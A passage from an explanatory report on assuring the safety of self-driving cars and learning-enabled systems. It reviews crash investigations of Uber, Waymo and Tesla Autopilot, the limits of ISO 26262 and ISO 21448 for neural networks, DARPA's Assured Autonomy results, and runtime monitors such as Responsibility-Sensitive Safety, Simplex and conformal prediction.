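Uber tested its cars extensively, and besides the Tempe crash, the NTSB lists 37 crashes and incidents involving them in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. In two more, a passer-by vandalised the car. In one of the remaining two, the test car hit a bent bollard, and in the other, the operator hit a parked car while swerving to avoid an oncoming vehicle. The list gives no mileage, so a crash rate can't be calculated from it, and the way the test cars braked may partly explain why they were hit from behind.

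Waymo's figures suggest that its operators prevented more collisions than occurred. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, almost all with a trained operator. The cars were involved in 18 collisions or minor contacts. Waymo also simulated what would have happened if the operators had not taken over, and found another 29. The simulations depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

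*The ironies of human factors* (2025) defends human supervisors more generally. It calls the variability of human behaviour "an indispensable asset" without which few of engineers' usual solutions would work, though engineers often treat it as a weakness to control. Uber's operator who swerved into a parked car is a modest example. The operator had to choose between two collisions, a situation that probably no procedure covered, and chose the safer one.

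These results came from trained employees whose only task was to supervise. Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. A customer who buys a car with driver assistance usually gets no training, and has bought it partly to make driving less work.

### Customers as supervisors: Autopilot

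In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into Autopilot because Teslas using it had hit emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier incidents. The agency reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use, and published its findings in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of those 211 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

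For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. Yet the drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention. NHTSA said Autopilot's controls on its use were too weak for the confidence that its capable steering and easy activation gave drivers. Autopilot also resisted small steering corrections and switched off its steering if the driver persisted. Other carmakers' systems that the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed steering, which makes it easier for drivers to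 stay involved.

The analysis can't show how often Autopilot users crash compared with other drivers. Tesla mostly received data from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags open in only about 18% of the crashes reported to police. A sample of crashes also leaves out the times when an attentive driver stepped in and prevented one. The evidence still shows that Tesla's checks often failed to keep drivers attentive, and that people died in crashes that attentive drivers could have avoided.

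Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, nearly every car it had sold in the United States with Autopilot's steering function. The remedy was a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent and added checks when drivers used the function away from controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose access to the function. In its recall report to NHTSA, Tesla acknowledged that the existing controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". But it maintained that the driver was responsible at all times, and said it was acting to resolve the investigation "while not concurring with the agency's analysis".

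Four months later, the agency opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and preliminary tests of updated cars as grounds for it. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. In May 2024, investigators wrote to Tesla that they could not find significant differences between the attention warnings before and after the update, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *NHTSA requests detailed data from Tesla on effectiveness of Autopilot OTA recall*. They asked how the company had tested the remedy and whether it had used research on human behaviour.

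These documents raise strong doubts about the update but don't settle whether it made drivers more attentive. By January 2026, Tesla had installed it in 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many drivers changed their behaviour, which is much harder to count.

The agency has since turned to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable level 2 system. In March 2026 it upgraded an investigation into how the system handles poor visibility, which now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon*. NHTSA lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system either didn't detect that its cameras could no longer see properly or warned the driver only immediately before impact. According to NHTSA (2026), it also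 lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Even an attentive driver who notices glare or fog can't see that the software has lost the car in front.

In two other fatal crashes, both in October 2025, a Tesla stopped in a live motorway lane and another vehicle hit it. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that driver assistance was engaged in both cars. Tesla redacted the crash descriptions and software versions as confidential business information, so outsiders can't tell why the cars stopped or whether the drivers had any warning. The Dutch vehicle authority, which approved Full Self-Driving for supervised use in April 2026, also kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request.

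### Remote assistance

Some cars no longer have a place for a supervisor. Tesla's Cybercab, which entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Any human judgement such a car needs has to come from someone who is not at the wheel.

Companies that run driverless taxis use remote assistance, in which a person gives the car advice but doesn't steer or brake it. *Fleet response* (Waymo, 2024) compares this to phoning a friend. Suppose a car reaches roadworks and can't tell which lane the cones have closed. It sends a question to an agent, who sees live video from the car's cameras and a three-dimensional view of what the software has detected. The agent might confirm which lane is open or suggest a path. The car uses the answer as one more input and remains in control.

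One agent can serve many cars because each needs help only occasionally. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This works as long as the requests are spread out. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars reached dark traffic lights at once and requested confirmation that they could proceed. The requests formed a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. An agent can also give the wrong answer, as one did in Austin in January 2026.

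Remote assistance is too slow for emergency braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and its video takes a quarter of a second to reach an agent who is already watching. The agent needs two seconds to recognise the danger and press a button, and the command takes another quarter of a second to return. The car travels 35 metres in that time and another 16 while braking, so it stops after 51 metres. With its own software reacting in half a second, it would stop after 23. In practice the agent would probably be helping another car, and the mobile connection might fail. The car therefore has to be able to reach a safe state without a reply from the agent.

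A faster connection would solve only part of the problem, because the car usually has to send a request for help first. In Tempe, the software did not place the pedestrian fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Until then, it calculated that its plan was safe, so it had no basis for requesting help.

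## From 2012: learned driving software and the idea of continual assurance

Developers have increasingly used example images to train driverless-car software to recognise pedestrians, especially since 2012, when a neural network won ImageNet, an annual image-recognition contest, by a wide margin. That year, Spanfelner and colleagues pointed out that ISO 26262 assumes engineers can fully specify what each component should do. Nobody has done this for a pedestrian detector, and the gap affects every later stage of the V-model.

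### A pedestrian detector in the V

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines where learned components don't fit the standard. They cause little trouble at the top of the standard's V model, where a team can require the car to identify pedestrians and trace that requirement to the hazard of hitting one.

The difficulty starts one level down, because a pedestrian can't be specified with a numerical limit as the steering software can. Salay and colleagues cite evidence that rules only partly capture human categories like this one, and that people also need examples. Some rules still help. For example, the software can assume that no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall and discard taller detections as false alarms. But this rule wouldn't help the software find a person the network had missed, and it would cause the software to discard a street performer on stilts.

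Engineers can specify the training images used in place of a definition, such as how many should show wheelchairs or wet roads at night, and check that the collection matches. But they can't show that it covers the hazard, because any collection is incomplete and the most dangerous cases are often the rarest. Good results on the training images are weak evidence, since training fits the network to those images. Engineers can estimate the error rate with a separate set of test images, but only for conditions like those in the set.

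At the bottom of the V, a reviewer normally reads the code and checks it against the design. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) observes that nothing in a learned component's source code traces back to a requirement. The code multiplies and adds numbers, and the same code could recognise pedestrians or cats, depending on its weights. There are often millions of weights, and no engineer chose any of them for a reason that a reviewer could check. Retraining on the same images may produce quite different weights, so an analysis of the old network may not apply to the new one.

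Code coverage fails as well. A typical network performs the same calculations on every image, so a single picture of an empty road can exercise all its code. *Panel Summaries and Notes* (Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues, 2019) records the view of a panel of safety experts that one test can therefore satisfy the coverage rules for aircraft software and reveal almost nothing about whether the network classifies correctly. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, adds that coverage also can't expose missing requirements or gaps in the training data.

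The software part of the standard lists 75 techniques, 34 of them for individual units of code. Salay and colleagues also found that about 40% of those 34 don't apply to learned components, including a rule against using one variable name for several purposes. Others apply with little or no change. For example, engineers can test extreme inputs without looking inside the network, or inject faults by altering its weights. The count shows how much of the standard needs rewriting, but it is a poor measure of the danger, because a missing specification matters far more than a rule about variable names. Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard should state the purpose of each technique, so that developers of learned components could achieve it another way. A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), proposed adaptations for each requirement in the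 software part.

### Building around the network

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, took a different approach. They expected certifying the learning algorithms themselves to remain very difficult, but thought developers could design the rest of the system so that existing safety methods still worked. They suggested pairing the complex driving function with a simpler monitor that handles safety, an arrangement similar to Simplex. ISO 26262 could already support this, since it lets developers assign lower integrity levels to separate parts that are redundant and sufficiently different from each other (*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, 2026).

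Salay and colleagues made a similar proposal for perception. Two pedestrian detectors with different designs and training images could check each other, and a disagreement would signal a possible mistake. This check can't catch a mistake that both detectors make. For example, if neither set of training images includes a person crawling, both detectors may report that the road is empty.

They also advised against end-to-end learning, in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues had trained a network to steer from raw sensor data. Such a system has no separate units to specify and test. An engineer might find a part of the network that responds to lane markings, but retraining on slightly different data could rearrange it.

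The industry has since moved in that direction. Waymo's model still produces an explicit list of objects, so engineers can at least check whether a pedestrian is on it. But if the planner also uses the model's internal representations, it may respond wrongly even when the list is correct.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends keeping such explicit interfaces even with today's large general-purpose models. A detector would report a pedestrian along with its uncertainty and the conditions in which the result should hold, or report "unknown" if those conditions weren't met. Separate components that engineers can check would then control the vehicle. This makes part of the system testable again, but it can't correct the error when the detector confidently misses a pedestrian.

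### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it is little help when every part works as its designers intended. This was largely the case in the Tempe crash, where the sensors detected the pedestrian and the software followed its rules for predicting her path, but the rules were inadequate. Salay and colleagues described another case, in which a driver stops paying attention because the driver-assistance system works so well, and recommended widening the standard's definition of a hazard to include it.

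A separate standard, ISO 21448, now covers much of this ground. ISO published a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a design that isn't good enough for the situations it meets, or from misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. It sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely:

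| | The car handles it safely | The car is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineers know about it** | An adult uses a crossing in daylight, and the car stops in every test. | A child steps out from behind a van, and tests show that the car can't stop in time. |
| **Engineers don't know about it** | A person crosses in a carnival costume. Nobody has tested this, but the car would stop. | A person crosses in another costume, which the network would mistake for a signpost. |

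Developers try to shrink both groups of dangerous scenarios, the known and the unknown. For a known danger, they can improve the software, lower the car's speed or exclude the scenario from the operational design domain. They then repeat the tests to confirm that the scenario is now safe. To find unknown dangers, they drive on public roads, vary conditions in simulation and study incidents. The standard requires them to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, not that no unknown dangers are left.

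A scenario's place in the table also depends on the software version. When retraining made Li and colleagues' planner worse, some scenarios moved from known and safe to dangerous, and the team found this out only because it reran those scenarios.

The standard is difficult to apply to learned components for other reasons. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, report that experts at a seminar found it "notoriously ambiguous" for this purpose. They also stressed that safety belongs to the whole system, so engineers can't tell how a detector's accuracy affects safety until they know how the car will use its output. For language models in cars, *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds both ISO 21448 and the AI specification ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete. One problem it raises is delay, since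 a correct answer is useless if it arrives after the car needed to brake.

### Why unknown situations keep appearing

Testing finds common situations quickly and rare ones slowly. If a situation occurs on average once in *m* miles, the chance that a fleet hasn't encountered it after *n* miles is about *e* raised to the power −*n*/*m*. One rare situation may hardly matter, but there may be very many of them.

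Suppose 10 kinds of unusual situation each occur once in 10,000 miles, 1,000 kinds once in a million miles, and 100,000 kinds once in 100 million miles. Each group produces one unusual event every 1,000 miles, so the rarest kinds together occur as often as the most common ones. The table shows what remains after different amounts of testing.

| Test miles | Kinds not yet seen | Average distance to the next new kind |
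|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 99,400 | 740 miles |
| 10 million | 90,500 | 1,100 miles |
| 100 million | 36,800 | 2,700 miles |

Increasing testing a hundredfold makes new situations less than four times as rare. Even after the longest test, a fleet driving 3.9 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would at first encounter about 1,400 new situations a week. Most would probably be harmless, but engineers couldn't know this in advance. New situations may be more or less common in reality than in this example, and changes in the world keep creating more.

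Engineers can estimate what share of future unusual events will be of kinds they haven't seen. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting Alan Turing with the idea, uses the share of events whose kind has appeared exactly once. After a million miles in the example, the log would contain about 3,000 unusual events, of which about 1,360 would be the only one of their kind, so the method predicts that about 45% of future unusual events will be of a new kind. It works only if someone notices and classifies each event. A pedestrian whom the software never detected, and whom the car happened not to hit, might not appear in the log.

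### DARPA's diagnosis

In August 2017 DARPA announced the Assured Autonomy programme to address these problems. Its manager, Sandeep Neema, said engineers had traditionally relied on rigorous design standards and system tests, but those standards were "developed primarily for human-in-the-loop systems" and didn't extend to highly autonomous systems that learn (DARPA, 2017). The usual approaches also assumed that systems "do not learn and evolve" once deployed.

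DARPA doubted that the obvious alternatives would work. Comparing a vehicle's accident rate with human drivers' could require millions of physical trials over decades, a problem that Kalra and Paddock had quantified for cars. Simulation needed fewer trials but gave little confidence about rare and catastrophic events. Machine learning had no mathematical framework that could guarantee correct behaviour, according to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*. Keeping an operator closely involved limited the benefits of autonomy and created new problems in sharing control.

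According to a slide from DARPA's briefing for the programme's prospective contractors, engineers could provide assurance for electronic brakes that a driver operates, but not if a camera and a trained network decided when to brake, or if the controller learned how the vehicle responds. Even if the brakes were identical, the old evidence didn't cover the decision to use them.

This diagnosis combines the lack of a human in the loop with learning after release, but the two problems don't always occur together. A driverless car with a fixed network has only the first. DARPA deliberately defined "learning-enabled component" broadly enough to include both fixed image classifiers and systems that learn in operation. For a fixed network, the remaining difficulty is that the world changes, which DARPA's proposed solution also covered.

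### Provisional assurance

DARPA called its solution continual assurance. Developers would provide provisional assurance at design time, then monitor, update and re-evaluate it in operation as the system and its surroundings changed. Rushby's runtime certification had already moved some checking into operation. Continual assurance would also revise confidence in the system as new evidence arrived. DARPA preferred standards that state goals over standards that prescribe a process.

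*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) shows how this might work for an unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. The claim in the safety case is that the aircraft follows the centreline. Engineers make this measurable by setting a limit on the distance, then calculate the probability that the aircraft stays within it, allowing for errors in the network's estimates.

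With a limit of 2 metres, suppose the network estimates that the aircraft is 1.2 metres to the right of the centreline. If its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the probability that the aircraft is within the limit is 99.6%. If glare increases the standard deviation to 0.8 metres, the same estimate gives only 84%. The aircraft could respond by slowing down or switching to a backup. (The 2-metre limit comes from *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), which also forecasts the probability several steps ahead. The other figures are invented.)

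The calculation's accuracy depends on its model of the network's errors. Engineers build that model from earlier data, so both the network and the model could be wrong on unfamiliar images. The aircraft might then report 99.6% when the true probability was much lower.

Proposals for cars have since included the general idea. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) keeps the V-model for development but adds monitoring after deployment as a separate phase of the safety argument, based on the specification ISO/TS 5083:2025.

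### The taxiing aircraft

Boeing's taxiing system, TaxiNet, produced the programme's most detailed published results. Its network estimates the aircraft's position and heading, and a handwritten controller steers. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested the system in a flight simulator. The testers at Berkeley had to find the network's weaknesses without being told which images Boeing had used to train it.

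Each run started with the aircraft up to 8 metres from the centreline and pointing up to 30 degrees away from it. The aircraft had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline and had to stay there until the 30-second run ended. It succeeded in only 55% of about 4,000 runs.

The team then looked for the causes. The network performed badly in the early morning, and it steered the aircraft off the runway where another runway crossed and hid the markings. It was also unreliable on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow moved across the image. When the team switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon problem disappeared. In the terms of ISO 21448, the team had turned an unknown danger into a known one.

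To find out which component was responsible, the team gave the controller the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate. The controller then passed every test it had failed before, so the network's estimates had caused the failures. This check requires a defined connection between the network and the controller. An end-to-end system might have no place to insert the true position.

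Finally, the team retrained the network offline on the same number of images, choosing a wider variety of scenes:

| Version | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |

Retraining fixed the problems with time of day and clouds, but the best version still failed about one run in six and couldn't handle the runway crossing. The team then began adding images of the crossing. The training and test images came from the same simulator, so the improvement might be smaller on a real runway.

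The programme also tested a small real aircraft. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that the aircraft detected an obstacle and steered around it, and stopped when something obscured the camera. DARPA doesn't say how many trials there were, or how often the monitors missed a danger or raised a false alarm. In another demonstration, the monitor intervened when Collins Aerospace used a learned component with a simulated defect, though responding to a defect that engineers have planted is easier than finding one that nobody expected.

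### On land and under water

DARPA's land trial used a Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle. HRL Laboratories built a component that sorted points from the vehicle's laser scanner into ground and everything else, so that the vehicle could find obstacles. The team wrote a computer-checked proof of some mathematical properties of its method, and a monitor measured how far the real vehicle departed from the mathematical model. The MRZR followed a planned path around obstacles. DARPA reports a significant improvement over a baseline system but gives no figures. It also doesn't report the monitor's accuracy, which matters as much as the proofs because they apply to the real vehicle only while it behaves like the model.

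Northrop Grumman, working with Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania, tested an undersea vehicle that inspected a structure on the seabed without a map. A slide in *Supply Chain Dilemmas* identifies the vehicle as an Iver3 and shows a neural network processing its sonar. DARPA says the vehicle needed much less time and energy, and combined work that would usually take several missions. These efficiency gains don't show how often the vehicle would have entered a dangerous state, or whether the assurance tools would have prevented it.

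### What the later phases added

After this first phase, DARPA wanted the tools to cover more hazards and cope better with changing surroundings. In 2021 Boeing demonstrated a learned collision-avoidance system on a full-size Cessna Caravan in Washington State. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a network that practised in a simple simulator for the equivalent of three years of flying. The network then planned a route around another aircraft for the existing autopilot to follow.

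The system avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route in 98% of more than 10,000 simulations. Most failures began with the two aircraft already too close together. In the simulations, the system had perfect information about the other aircraft, which never reacted. Osipychev and colleagues considered a 2% failure rate too high to use the system without a monitor. They left the data from the real flights for a separate paper.

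Collins Aerospace built such a monitor, which compared the network's plan with one from a backup planner and chose between them. Its tests included a deliberately defective network. A formal analysis of Boeing's network also found a fault that the overall success rate didn't account for. According to Cofer, the network didn't always turn away when the other aircraft approached at the minimum distance.

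The analysis was possible because the network was small, with eight inputs, such as speeds and distances, and two hidden layers of 256 units. By contrast, the taxiing network that Asaadi and colleagues describe takes 216,000 numbers from each image and has more than two million adjustable parameters. A car's pedestrian detector is also a vision system, and its failure can kill people. Cofer concluded in 2023 that developers could make progress with simple networks and with uses where failure does little harm, but that vision systems could not yet meet the strictest requirements.

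Boeing continued the taxiing work after the programme's first trials. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* on demonstrations with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which wanted to work out what regulators should require of such systems.

### Fixed networks and systems that kept learning

Although DARPA had emphasised systems that "learn and evolve", the programme's best-documented results came from fixed networks. Boeing trained the taxiing and collision-avoidance networks offline, and Fremont and colleagues also retrained TaxiNet offline. DARPA's accounts of the land and undersea trials describe vehicles that monitored their surroundings and changed their plans, but don't mention any network changing its parameters in operation. The Collins team's aims included safety limits on adaptation during operation, but its first demonstration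 used a simulated defect.

The programme therefore provides little evidence about how to assure online learning. It is more relevant to today's self-driving cars, which also use fixed networks between releases and meet changing conditions. Its strongest results, though, concern finding faults before release and responding to planted defects. It published much less about whether a provisional safety estimate stayed accurate as conditions changed.

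In 2021, DARPA returned to learning in operation with another programme, Learning Introspective Control. Military vehicles often receive new equipment that changes their safe operating limits in ways the original designers couldn't anticipate, according to DARPA (2021). The programme aimed to let a vehicle's controller learn these changes for itself. DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024) reports that the programme had tested the technology on Army robots by March 2024.

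In a later trial, Aurora Flight Sciences and MIT tested an adaptive controller on uncrewed boats. The boats spent 63% of the time in the safe operating zone under manual control, 82% when the controller assisted a person and 94% when it guided the boat, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Aurora Flight Sciences Demonstrates AI Control on USVs*. The time to recover from a hazard fell by 34% with assistance and 61% when the controller guided the boat. These comparisons are with manual control, so they can't separate the benefit of learning from that of automation.

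## From 2017: monitors that check the car as it drives

Driving software changes with every release, but a runtime monitor can stay the same. If engineers could verify the monitor once and keep it, they would have some protection against a bad update that testing missed. Some monitors check whether the car is about to do something unsafe, such as driving too close to the car ahead. Others check whether a learned component's interpretation of the scene is likely to be correct. Researchers have proved guarantees for both kinds, under stated assumptions. But an experiment in 2022 showed that an unchanged monitor can prevent a smaller share of crashes after the driving software improves.

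### A formula for a safe distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They thought it was naive to prove safety by mileage, since a fleet would need to drive about 30 billion miles to support a claim of one death per billion hours. RSS limits what the planner may do regardless of how the planner works, so the rules still apply after retraining.

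RSS turns five pieces of common sense into formulas: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The first rule gives a minimum following distance, *d*:

*d* = *v* × *t* + *a* × *t*² / 2 + (*v* + *a* × *t*)² / (2 × *b*) − *u*² / (2 × *B*)

Here *v* is the car's speed, *u* is the speed of the car ahead and *t* is the response time. In the worst case, the car accelerates at *a* during the response time and then brakes at only *b*, while the car ahead brakes at *B*. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

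Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. During the response time the car behind covers 10 metres, plus another 0.25 metres because it is accelerating, and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs 55.1 metres to stop. The car ahead stops in 25 metres, so the minimum distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. At this speed, that is a gap of about two seconds, which matches a common rule of thumb for drivers.

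If the gap falls below 40.4 metres, the car has half a second to respond. It must then brake at 4 metres per second squared or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A monitor can check this rule at any moment because the condition depends only on present values such as speed and distance, as *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains.

The proof covers each dangerous moment in turn. When the gap first becomes too small, the car has just enough room for the required braking to work. The braking ends with either a safe gap or a stationary car, so the next dangerous moment also begins with enough room. When several vehicles are nearby, the car calculates a limit for each and obeys the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs for cars driving in the same direction and for cars meeting head-on in one lane.

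### What the guarantee depends on

According to Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, a self-driving car that follows these rules will "never cause an accident". It can still be in one, because a car with traffic on every side can't stop another driver from hitting it. In one example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a pedestrian waits at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. Under RSS, the car may keep its normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car hits her but isn't responsible under the rules.

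*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* points out that nobody can ensure future safety without assumptions about other vehicles. Mobileye therefore goes too far when it also writes that its worst-case reasoning gives a guarantee that holds whatever other road users do. The example assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared. If it brakes at 10, it stops in 20 metres and the car behind hits it at about 23 km/h. Assuming harder braking would require a larger gap. With no limit on braking, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and stay 65 metres back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the assumed values.

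The car's own braking is uncertain too. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists wet, worn and overheated brakes, steep hills and tight bends among the things that reduce it. If the car in the example could brake at only 3 metres per second squared instead of 4, it would hit the car ahead at about 38 km/h.

Koopman and colleagues also found crashes that the original formula misses. The formula compares where the two cars stop, but a car with better brakes than the one ahead can hit it before either has stopped. Suppose the braking figures in the example were reversed, so that the car ahead brakes at 4 and the car behind at 8. The formula then gives a minimum distance of zero, but the car behind needs at least 1.9 metres, because it closes the gap by that much before its stronger brakes take effect. The researchers added a term for such cases.

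One proposal for dealing with changing conditions is to divide the operational design domain into small parts, each with strict limits on things like friction and slope. A proof of safety would hold within each part. The remaining uncertainty would be whether the car had recognised which part it was in, for example whether the road ahead was icy.

The largest assumption is that the software has detected the car ahead, because the monitor can't check the distance to a car that the software has missed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed using separate sensing systems, so that at least two could detect any object. If each missed a dangerous object once in about 30,000 hours, and the misses were independent, both would miss one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Developers could test whether each system met the 30,000-hour figure with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving.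 But heavy rain or an unusual object might make both systems fail at once, and then joint misses would be far more common than once in a billion hours.

RSS also needs an assumption about objects that no sensor can see. If a child is hidden behind a parked car, RSS lets the self-driving car assume that the child won't suddenly enter its path. The self-driving car could therefore follow the rules and still hit a child who steps out.

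### Simplex with its own obstacle detector

In the Simplex design, a switch hands control to a simple backup when the main controller gets close to danger. The switch in the earlier example needed the distance to a lorry, which was 42 metres, and in a self-driving car a neural network usually supplies that measurement. An error in the network could therefore stop the switch from protecting against that same error.

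A design called Perception Simplex adds a second obstacle detector that uses no machine learning. The detector uses geometry to group the points returned by a lidar, a laser scanner. Its designers proved that it will detect any obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least *k* × *x* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the method.

With invented values of 0.01 for *k* and 0.2 metres for *b*, the detector would find an obstacle half a metre high from 30 metres away. A car that starts braking after half a second and slows at 6 metres per second squared could then safely drive at up to 58 km/h. The detector would be guaranteed to find an obstacle 30 centimetres high only from 10 metres away, which would limit the car to 30 km/h. The guarantee therefore depends on how small an obstacle engineers decide the car may ignore.

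Perception Simplex can respond only by stopping, and it can't distinguish obstacles in the car's lane from those beside it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) adds two-way communication to reduce unnecessary stops. The safety layer can use the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries, so it brakes for an obstacle in the lane but only releases the throttle for one in the next lane. It can also alert the planner to an obstacle that the network missed, so the planner may be able to find a safe route before the safety layer stops the car.

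Safety engineers normally forbid a safety layer from using unverified outputs. Bansal and colleagues allow it only if the output and the network's obstacle detection do not depend on each other. The safety layer may use lane detection, but not a processing stage that feeds the network's obstacle detector, because a fault in that stage could mislead both the network and the safety layer.

Using lane information makes the safety layer less effective when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane fault leads to a crash 20% of the time, an undetected obstacle does so 90% of the time, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer half the time. If both faults occur, the chance of a crash is 92% with no safety layer, 20% with Perception Simplex and 56% with the new design. Neither design's guarantees cover this case.

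The case may not be rare, because both outputs in the tests came from a single network, TransFuser++. Neither output was calculated from the other, so the condition held, but glare or a bad round of retraining could degrade both.

Bansal and colleagues tested the designs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with ten runs for each setting. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network driving on an empty road and replayed its commands with an obstacle present.

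| System | Runs that hit an obstacle in the lane | Runs that finished the route past an obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, using lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

TransFuser++ can't accept instructions from the safety layer, so the team tested that link separately with another planner and simulator. That planner found a way past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. No test has yet combined the two links in one vehicle. The CARLA tests used roads without traffic in clear daylight. The proof assumes that sensors work, lane detection is correct, and obstacles are stationary or moving away, so the guarantee doesn't cover a pedestrian crossing the road.

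A Simplex monitor also detects only the dangers its designers defined. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, planted faults in a simulated car's high-level commands so that the car skipped required checkpoints or entered restricted areas. A Simplex monitor designed to prevent collisions detected none of these faults in 108 runs, because a car can enter a closed street without being about to hit anything. A monitor that predicted whether the car could still complete its journey within the rules detected 59% of the faults, and the share of successful journeys rose from 44% to 73%.

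### How far to rely on a detector

A different approach is to estimate whether the network's answer is likely to be right. Most image classifiers produce a percentage for each label, but it is often too high. Conformal prediction instead gives a set of possible labels and a limit on how often that set will leave out the correct one.

*Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2020) applied the method to traffic signs. Engineers first reserve some labelled images, called the calibration set, that the network hasn't trained on. They score each image by how poorly it fits its correct label. One way is to find the 15 training images that the network represents most similarly to it and count how many have a different label.

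When a new image arrives, the monitor calculates a score for every possible label. For each label, it then calculates the share of calibration images that scored at least as high. A small share means the label is an unusually bad fit. The monitor keeps each label whose share is above a chosen error limit.

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration images, and a new image gives these invented results:

| Possible label | Calibration images with a score at least as high | Share |
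|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 310 | 31% |
| Cyclist | 14 | 1.4% |
| Signpost | 2 | 0.2% |

With an error limit of 2%, only "pedestrian" remains, and the monitor accepts it. Lowering the limit to 1% keeps "cyclist" as well, so the monitor raises an alarm. If no label remained, the image might be unlike anything in the training data.

The guarantee holds because, if the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the score of its correct label is equally likely to have any rank among their scores. The chance that it falls among the worst-fitting 2% is therefore about 2%, however accurate the network is.

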